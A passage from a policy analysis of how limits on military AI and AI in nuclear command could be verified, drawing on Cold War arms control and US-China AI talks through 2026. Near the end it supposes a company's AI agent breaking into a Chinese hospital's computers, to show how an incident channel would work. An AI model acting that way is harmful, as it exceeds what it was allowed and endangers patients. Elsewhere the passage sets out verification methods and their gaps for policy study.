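Limits on some autonomous weapons would be easier to check than limits on others. Small drones are already among the hardest cases because military and civilian models are so alike. A large uncrewed warship is visible from space and doesn't look much like a cargo ship, so a rival could count such ships. But nobody can tell from the outside whether software or a distant operator picks the targets, so limits on numbers would be easier to check than limits on autonomy.

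A technology's place in the table can change. Talks on freezing the number of ballistic missiles failed in 1964, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed on limits with the Soviet Union.

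Governments could make command systems easier to tell apart in a similar way. Kimball's firebreaks and the Future of Life Institute's separate launch network both depend on physically separating launch authority from the software that gives warning or advice. An inspector can look for a cable between two racks without understanding the code on either. A hidden radio link could defeat this check, but looking for one is an ordinary engineering task.

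### How often inspectors would have to catch a cheat

The two-state game gives a rough idea of how much checking is enough. In its harder version, a state scores 5 points if it alone integrates AI, 4 if both states refrain, 2 if both integrate, and 0 if it alone refrains.

Suppose State B shows restraint, and inspectors or spies would detect cheating by State A with probability *d*. If caught, A loses *L* points. A gets 4 points from restraint and an average of 5 − *dL* from cheating, so it shows restraint if *dL* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 4 points, a chance of detection above one in four is enough to deter cheating. At 30 per cent, for example, A would average only 3.8 points from cheating.

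A penalty of 4 is plausible in this game. If B responds to a breach by integrating AI too, A gets 2 points a round instead of 4, so it loses 4 points over two rounds.

A may also doubt that B will comply. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B's restraint, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 2 + 3*p* − *dL* from cheating. A then chooses restraint only if *p* is above 2 − *dL*. This assumes that A would be penalized even if B were cheating too, which makes restraint look easier to sustain.

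False accusations also raise the detection chance needed for A's restraint. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability *f*, and that state suffers the same penalty, restraint holds only if (*d* − *f*)*L* is greater than 1. The table gives the detection chance needed in each case.

| Penalty (*L*) | B is sure to restrain | B is 50% likely to restrain | B is sure to restrain, but 10% of compliant states face a false accusation |
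|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 60% |
| 4 | Over 25% | Over 37.5% | Over 35% |
| 8 | Over 12.5% | Over 19% | Over 22.5% |

The chance of detection, *d*, can rise over time. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach in any one year, they have a 27 per cent chance over three years, which in the simplest case is enough to deter a breach if the penalty is 4. Negotiators could therefore ban slow preparations as well as the final act, for instance by forbidding states to train crews on a system that launches by itself. But if a state prepared in secret and turned on forbidden software only in a crisis, inspectors would have perhaps a day to detect the software in use.

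Governments could raise *L* by agreeing in advance how they would respond to a breach, or by tying compliance to something the other side wants, such as access to chips. They could also make violations a crime under national law, so that the officials involved would risk prison.

Nobody has published a measured detection rate for military software that a capable state was trying to hide. The penalty for cheating is just as uncertain, because an accuser may have to expose a spy to prove the charge and may prefer to keep quiet. A state that cheats to win a war may also not care about its reputation afterwards.

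The easier version of the game is probably more realistic for launch authority. In that version, a state that trusts its rival would not cheat even if *d* were zero. Checks still reduce the need for trust. If *dL* is 1, the chance that B will show restraint only has to be one-third for A, rather than two-thirds. Lin's argument is weakest for launch authority, because a poor check could be useful for a rule that few states want to break. He is probably right about software that finds submarines, where the gain from cheating might be far more than one point.

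### What the proposed methods could catch

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check rules on large AI projects. States could build security features into chips, tap the data that passes between chips, or measure the chips' power consumption with sensors. They could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a combination of these could eventually work, but until research has advanced a good deal, a state under inspection could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices.

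Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but a missile-warning program might run on one server. The table lists some of their methods, adapted to nuclear command, and others from conventional arms control.

| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of where AI is in use | Contradictions with budgets, later declarations or a defector's account | Anything a state consistently leaves out |
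| Demonstrations of procedure | A design that lets an order go out without a person | A different procedure on other days |
| Observed exercises | Launchers that move before an officer gives the order | Settings that the military saves for war |
| Audits of tests without sight of code | Missing or failed tests | A switch to another version after the audit |
| Hardware-based checks | Undeclared large-scale training; altered software on a monitored machine | Small programs, and machines that nobody declared |
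| Whistleblowers and interviews | Breaches that many people know about | Breaches by a small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | New sites, purchases and unusual activity; sometimes the software itself | Most changes inside closed networks |

Declarations prove little by themselves, but they give other governments specific claims to check and make evasion more visible. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove what they had been kept from seeing.

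Demonstrations and exercises fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour when states can't limit a capability. In a demonstration, foreign officers might watch a false alert pass through a training copy of a command system and note who had to approve each step. The host could fake the demonstration, but this is harder if the visitors choose the date and the crew, because many more people would have to take part in the deception.

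Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that when rules govern behaviour, a rival can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. This may be tolerable when a drone strays across a border, but a rule would be useless if others could check it only by watching an unauthorised nuclear launch. Exercises therefore matter more for nuclear command, because some breaches may appear in rehearsal.

Audits that don't show inspectors the code would apply the approach of the INF missile sensor to software. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system read an organization's code and research records and report only possible violations to human inspectors. The inspectors would have to be sure that this review took place every time and that nobody could trick the AI. The paper also suggests placing full-time auditors at high-risk organizations, like the inspectors whom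 American regulators have stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. No nuclear-armed state is likely to host a rival's auditor in a command post. A neutral auditor might be easier to accept, but the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives states a reason to doubt that an auditor would be neutral.

A digital fingerprint could reveal whether software has changed since an audit. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a program, and altering even one character of the program produces a different code. An auditor could record the fingerprint and compare it at the next visit, without reading the program, to detect a substitution on the machine examined. This would not show that the original program obeyed the rules, or that the military wasn't actually relying on a second machine. Every routine update would also require a new audit.

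Hardware-based checks would make such comparisons harder to fake, because chips could record what ran on them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 of these mechanisms and finds that those most necessary for treaties are the least mature. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Other tools work only if owners cooperate. Programs that recognize AI training from a data centre's power and network use have reached 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Ansari thinks treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, and need not make it impossible.

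Fujimoto and Benz hope that limits on computing power will work better for military AI than for AI in general. They suspect that computing power corresponds more closely to danger in military systems, but say this hypothesis still needs testing. But Baker and colleagues point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose. For example, software that forwards a launch order needs no advanced chips.

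Insiders might reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. The United Nations learned the extent of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel. Verification can't rely on such chance events, but governments can offer witnesses protection. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready for use, though their success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Only a few engineers may need to know about a forbidden setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some states would spend billions of dollars to evade verification.

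National intelligence has the best record, because it needs no permission. In the 1920s the British Admiralty saw no need to inspect foreign shipyards, since it expected to hear about any new battleship soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many later agreements protected such spying by forbidding each party to interfere with the other's technical means of observation, such as satellites.

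Satellites can't read code, so to check compliance an intelligence agency would have to recruit someone inside the command system or hack into it. Hacking is dangerous because the system's owner could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack. A treaty on AI in nuclear command might therefore have to forbid the kind of spying that would best detect breaches.

No single method looks reliable, but combining several weak ones can improve the chance of detection. Three methods that each had a 10 per cent chance of finding a breach would together have a 27 per cent chance, but only if they were independent. A state that hid the forbidden program on a separate network and told only five people would defeat most of them at once.

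### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works note AI's speed and the leading role of private companies. They also point out that software is intangible and that governments lack a shared view of AI's dangers like the one the bombing of Hiroshima created for nuclear weapons.

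The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, a problem with no direct nuclear equivalent.

Most of these works deal with AI in general, and Hatz left out proposals to extend existing agreements or law to uses such as military decision support. Some of the differences matter less for nuclear command, because governments own the systems and replace them slowly, and their leaders already agree that an accidental launch would be a disaster. The American network, for example, last had a big upgrade in the 1980s. But software is intangible, and that is as serious a problem for nuclear command as for any other use.

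Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful for explaining rivalry, identifying what won't work and making ambitious proposals respectable. The review also cites Mauricio Baker, who was more hopeful about verification. He argued in 2023 that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before, provided they focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Focusing on chips might work for the largest models, but it would do little for a small warning program.

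### What follows for the choice of instrument

A rule can be law even if nobody can verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force, although the Soviet Union breached it. Fujimoto and Benz attribute its lack of inspections to the spread of biological research, the large role of private industry and the overlap between civilian and military work, all of which apply to AI. Even without inspections, the convention gives governments a clear standard for condemning any breach that comes to light.

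The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, is a more encouraging precedent. Vaynman and Volpe found that the treaty has no verification provisions because American officials trusted their own intelligence. According to a 1966 American report, the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide such weapons. A ban on automated launch would have to rely more on states having little reason to cheat, because outsiders can't watch a command network as they can watch an orbit.

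Limits on military AI are hard to verify whether they are set out in talks or in treaties, so this difficulty is not by itself a reason to prefer talks. A general's statement in a meeting that a person approves every alert is as hard to check as a government's promise of the same thing in a treaty. Other countries also have difficulty checking whether a government follows its own national rules. A treaty can make honest statements more likely by requiring declarations and penalising false ones. Talks can begin with things that visitors can see, such as a military exercise.

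A binding ban on AI for decision support could do some harm. Countries would gain by cheating and outsiders would seldom detect it, but Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor. A country with a free press and an inquisitive legislature would therefore probably have to comply, while a more secretive rival could ignore the ban.

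## What Cold War talks and treaties achieved

Advocates of dialogue and of treaties both cite the Cold War as evidence. Between 1963 and 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, agreed on rules for their warships, limited their missiles and missile defences, renounced biological weapons and promised to consult whenever a crisis threatened to turn nuclear. Only some of these steps significantly changed what the two armed forces did.

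### The hotline

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, trace the idea of a direct line between American and Soviet leaders to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested it to American officials. Both governments had made formal proposals by June 1962, but the negotiations stalled. That October the superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the crisis led them to set up the line. During the crisis, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to arrive. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes Kennedy's advisers guessing at Soviet intentions from two contradictory letters.

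After that, Washington made a new proposal in December 1962, Moscow accepted it in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. The introduction printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) lists accident, miscalculation and surprise attack as the dangers that made the line necessary. The governments chose a teletype over a telephone because they feared that leaders speaking live might lose their tempers or be mistranslated.

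The best evidence on how leaders used the hotline comes from the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, because the messages from that war are the only ones scholars can easily read. Neither side used the hotline as the war approached, from 12 May to 4 June. During the six days of fighting, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson and Kosygin then used the hotline for the kind of exchange its designers had wanted. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Soviet officers would not misread the flights. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

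Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten war. If Israel did not stop fighting, he wrote, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Johnson ordered the American fleet closer to Syria but made no threat in his reply, and the fighting soon ended. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mainly to calm judgment in Washington and find only partial support for Johnson's later claim that the hotline had eased the situation. Later presidents also used the hotline to apply pressure. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message about the war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure", as he put it.

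The governments using the line were also slower than the line itself. On 6 June, a Soviet message went out about ten hours after the leadership decided on it. On 10 June, a KGB officer had orders to find out informally how the United States would respond to Soviet intervention, but his lunch with an American official took place too late to matter. Similar delays could affect the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026, since an official who has to explain a malfunction must first find out what the software did.

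### Incidents at sea

In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the next year, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids crews to simulate attacks on the other side's ships. Ships that shadow the other navy must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, but the agreement sets no specific distance. Naval officers from both countries meet each year to review how the rules have worked.

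The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But it held up well during crises. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, two large fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean for weeks without a clash. The annual reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed to this, because both navies already wanted to avoid accidents.

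The naval agreement is binding, though supporters of dialogue like to cite it for its meetings. It took effect on signature, renews itself every three years, and requires a party to give six months' notice before leaving. The hotline is also based on a signed memorandum. So the two most practical achievements that people credit to Cold War talks both rested on written agreements, and the naval one probably worked as well as it did because it obliged officers to keep talking.

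### Pugwash and missile defence

From 1957, the Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from the Soviet Union, the West and non-aligned countries to discuss nuclear weapons. Admirers credit them with persuading the Soviet government to accept limits on missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case for this in *Unarmed Forces*. Rani tests his argument step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*.

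American scientists had concluded that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely. Suppose each of two rivals has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. In a full attack, 800 warheads would get through. But if one side struck first and destroyed 800 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence could stop the remaining 200. Each side would therefore have a reason to fire first in a crisis, and in calmer times would build more warheads to overwhelm the other's defence.

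There is good evidence that this argument changed Soviet scientists' minds. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) recounts that in 1964 American scientists put the argument to senior Soviet colleagues, including Lev Artsimovich, and proposed a treaty. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical that January but grew more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who knew him credited those meetings. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a letter in which a Soviet group later recalled that American physicists had helped to convince its senior colleagues.

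Small meetings seem to have mattered more than the Pugwash conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, emphasizes a study group that grew out of Pugwash. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side of the group from 1962 to 1975.

There is much less evidence that the scientists changed their leaders' minds. Kosygin was still arguing for missile defence when he met Johnson in June 1967, three years after the scientists' talks. The scientists had access to the leadership, but few records show what they told the leaders. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped that missile defence would work, in which case the scientists' warnings were probably decisive, or they may already have decided that it would not, and so gave up little by limiting it.

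*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains the timing of the agreement with little reference to scientists. Nixon's missile-defence programme had survived a Senate vote by one, the Vietnam War was going badly, and he needed a diplomatic success. Soviet leaders wanted recognition as equals. Neither motive explains why they limited missile defence more strictly than other weapons. The scientists' influence may well explain that, since *The emergence of cooperation* traces the underlying ideas to American experts. Pugwash probably had more influence on the content of the agreement than on its timing.

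### SALT I and the warheads it left out

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement limited launchers (land-based silos and submarine launch tubes) because satellites could count them. It did not limit warheads, and the United States was then fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile hit several separate targets.

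Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. The country had 1,054 such missiles. If half of them carried three warheads and the rest one, then even with no new silos the number of warheads would rise from 1,054 to about 2,100.

The table shows the caps and how warhead numbers changed. The warhead figures are rounded estimates and include bombs on long-range aircraft, which the agreement also did not limit.

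| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Cap on submarine launchers | 656, or 710 if it retired older launchers | 740, or 950 if it retired older launchers |
| Warheads in 1972, when the parties signed | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Warheads in 1977, when the agreement expired | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| Warheads in 1990 | 10,500 | 10,300 |

The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs in 1970, two years before SALT I was signed, so the negotiators left out a technology that already existed. Even so, the omission is usually cited as an example of technology outrunning a treaty. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a "MIRVed world" more carefully. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, counters that Kissinger and every other key participant knew warhead numbers would rise steeply.

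In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), Kissinger explained why MIRVs had not been banned. He said they were the only funded American programme that could counter the Soviet missile build-up, and that American officials doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten their own. He also said that Soviet negotiators had ignored hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) asks why anyone would only hint at something so important.

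The American advantage did not last. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a study of the decision, Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. Many Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. The two countries signed a ban on land-based missiles with several warheads only in 1993, in START II, which never took effect.

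The cap on launchers still had some value. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* says that the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks. It might not have kept building so fast, but at that pace it would have had about 1,000 more by the time the agreement expired, and could eventually have put MIRVs on those too.

The lesson for AI in nuclear command is more about states' motives than about slow drafting. If a state has an advantage in some kind of decision-support software, its negotiators will try to leave that software out of a treaty, and an up-to-date definition will not stop them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes, including giving the parties a competitive advantage. A government may therefore accept limits on some military AI because it expects to gain an advantage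 elsewhere.

### Thirty years of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, and in 1974 the parties reduced this to one. Neither country built a nationwide defence during the treaty's 30 years, partly because the technology worked poorly. The United States shut its only permitted site in 1976, a few months after opening it.

The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied a violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could point to a specific rule and the building that broke it, but it would have no such physical evidence of illegal software in a command post.

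The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ended more because of possible missile threats from North Korea, Iraq and Iran than because of any Soviet breach. In the 1990s the Clinton administration tried to negotiate an amendment allowing a limited defence against a small arsenal or an accidental launch. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that those negotiations failed and that President George W. Bush then left the treaty to build missile defences.

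### Two promises without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the worst failure among the treaties. Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the convention changed little in the United States. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme, doing much of the work at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug enterprise. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

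In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. The outside world learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

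This record also counts against a simple defence of dialogue. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, reproduce a Soviet assessment from September 1972 that credits Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention. The assessment came from the papers of a leading Soviet participant, who had reason to overstate Pugwash's influence. Even if it was right, the scientists' discussions had helped produce a treaty that his own government broke.

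The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1973, required much less. The Soviets first wanted both countries to renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger feared this would undermine NATO, which relied on the American nuclear threat to offset larger Soviet armies. After more than a year of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a general aim of avoiding nuclear war and a duty to consult urgently if one seemed possible. Kissinger called the result "marginally useful" and doubted it had been "worth the effort". Negotiators usually praise their own agreements, which makes his low opinion somewhat more credible.

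The agreement was first tested four months later, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Kissinger flew to Moscow to arrange a ceasefire, the sort of consultation the agreement required. But when Brezhnev threatened to send Soviet troops unilaterally, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without consulting him first. The agreement did not say which military steps required a call to the other side, and today's pledges on human control have the same gap.

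### New START and what has replaced it

Later treaties limited warheads, which SALT I had left out. New START, in force from 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, though it counted each bomber as one warhead. Inspectors could visit a base and check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

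Without inspections, warhead counts became less certain. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a US compliance report for 2024 as concluding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during part of the year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. American officials objected that the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

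No treaty has replaced it, and by early December no negotiations on a successor were under way. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient", and notes that the P5 have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

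### Did talks come first?

Governments have to meet to negotiate a text, so the fact that every Cold War agreement followed some talks is weak evidence that earlier talks made it possible. Earlier talks probably did make the ABM Treaty possible. Scientists discussed limiting missile defences in 1964, eight years before the treaty, and the idea was ready when leaders wanted an agreement. Talks also produced a workable proposal for the hotline, but it took the Cuban crisis to get it signed. Other talks, including a 1958 conference on surprise attack, produced no agreement.

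This suggests that talks can prepare options for a moment that nobody can schedule. Kubbig lists timing among the conditions for Pugwash's success, along with lasting networks and a search for common interests. Treaties can also create talks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement requires annual reviews, and the ABM Treaty used a standing commission in which the two sides regularly discussed compliance.

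Agreements may also be a sign that danger is already falling. Cameron describes how Khrushchev gave up confrontation after the Cuban missile crisis, and how Moscow settled its dispute with the West over Berlin through diplomacy in the early 1970s. The superpowers might therefore have grown less likely to fight even without SALT I. Both sides made their deepest cuts in nuclear weapons as the Cold War ended and afterwards, when they had less use for the weapons.

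One way to reduce this problem is to look at how well agreements worked after relations worsened. By that test, the naval rules did best and the hotline did fairly well. The ABM Treaty survived the hostility of the early 1980s, but New START's inspections did not survive the war in Ukraine. The two agreements that relied only on promises did worst, and the Soviet Union broke one of them even while relations were good.

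The choice of examples can also mislead. People study Pugwash because it seems to have worked, as a historian of arms control pointed out in objecting to Rani's case study. Rani replies that the case is meant to show how much unofficial talks can achieve at their best. It cannot show how often they succeed. Some successes are also missed, because a war that a quick explanation prevented leaves no record.

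### What is different about AI

Private companies had little say in Cold War arms control. They built missiles for governments, which decided what to deploy and what to limit. Companies play a much larger part in AI. A navy knows when one of its ships has hit something, but the company that sells a military its language model may notice a fault before the military does. An incidents agreement for AI would therefore need national laws requiring companies to report such faults to their own governments.

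More countries also matter now than when SALT I needed only two governments to agree. The ABM Treaty ended partly because of other countries' missiles, and China's build-up was one reason Washington gave for not simply continuing New START's limits. An American-Chinese agreement on AI in nuclear command would face the same pressure from Russia, and perhaps from India and Pakistan.

Slow preparation is less useful when the technology changes quickly. Missile defence improved slowly, so the scientists of 1964 could spend years on their argument and it was still correct in 1972. An argument about a particular AI model may be out of date within months. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted more than 50 years, but its 1972 definitions cover only crewed warships and "manned" military aircraft, so drones and uncrewed ships fall outside it.

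## What talks between the United States and China have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in May 2024, so the official record covers only about two and a half years. It consists of one sentence about nuclear weapons that both governments published, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding on military AI that only American officials have described.

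### Expert meetings and the Geneva talks

The Brookings-Tsinghua expert dialogue had been running for more than four years when officials met. A separate Track 1.5 series between Chinese agencies and American participants began in 2023. Its third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI, trade and political trust on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). These meetings helped specialists understand each other, but it is hard to show that they led to any official text.

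The official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. American questions about how China tests its military software would therefore have gone to officials who don't do that testing. The mismatch may have been smaller, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's science and industry ministries took part in a supporting role.

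Washington wanted to use the talks to manage specific security risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. No second round took place before President Biden left office.

### The sentence of November 2024

After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

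Two former American officials described the background in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, who was then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea strange because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. The United States adopted its own pledge in 2022. According to Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, it then spent about two years seeking a similar pledge from China.

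Vaddi thinks getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting is a success by the standards of American-Chinese arms control, but he said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." McGuire stressed that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

The 2024 sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, unlike the American pledge of 2022. Vaddi gave an example in which a president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then attack their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works that way today. If one did, the 2024 sentence would still be true, because a person would have decided to use nuclear weapons.

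McGuire would not want much broader wording. He called a ban on all AI in nuclear command "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning. He would set firm limits only on AI's role in the first decision to use nuclear weapons and, for the foreseeable future, on fully autonomous nuclear weapons.

The statement therefore required little of either country. American policy already went further, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine order a launch. The statement was useful because it put China's position on record, which gave later negotiators something to build on, though they did not do so for 18 months. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24 in May 2026, found that little further cooperation on AI had followed.

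### A restart inside the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, expected a broader agenda than in 2024 and suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

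Trade negotiators took over the subject from diplomats and science officials. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was practical because the trade teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. At those meetings in New York, officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

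This arrangement gives the AI dialogue a regular place to meet, but the officials in charge of tariffs do not run nuclear forces. It also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that was due to expire on 10 November, which the governments extended by only two months. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too.

### The September texts

Before their summit on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development must always stay under human control (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). The two governments still published nearly identical texts over the next two days. The table uses the White House fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the Chinese State Council's text as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),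 and the Chinese foreign ministry's comment on the name from Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To discuss risks and benefits of SI | To discuss risks and benefits of AI |
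| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The White House announced that the leaders had agreed on a word to use instead of "AI", but China would say only that it respected the American choice, and it kept using "AI". This probably does little harm here, because the matching texts make clear that both governments mean existing technology and not a future machine. It is also a minor reason to be cautious about oral understandings.

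Neither passage mentions armed forces or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the White House fact sheet reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says that Trump called for arms control negotiations with Russia and China, but it does not connect these to AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the dialogue cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. So the September agreement introduced a new subject and did not extend the 2024 statement to warning or targeting.

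### How the incident channel would have to work

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers on a Friday night. The company has to notice the break-in and establish that the agent is its own. It must then tell a government office, where someone who can read the technical logs decides whether the case is serious enough to report to China. An American official calls a Chinese counterpart, who must be on duty and have authority to act. The American has to pass on enough information for Chinese engineers to stop the agent.

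That last requirement is difficult, because the hospital's engineers may need to know which software flaw the agent used in order to protect the hospital. The same flaw might work against other targets, including some that American intelligence agencies are watching. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

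Triolo also said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such a system exist. California passed a law in 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. But California's reports go to the state rather than the federal government, and China's rule was written for hacked or broken networks rather than unwanted model behavior in a laboratory.

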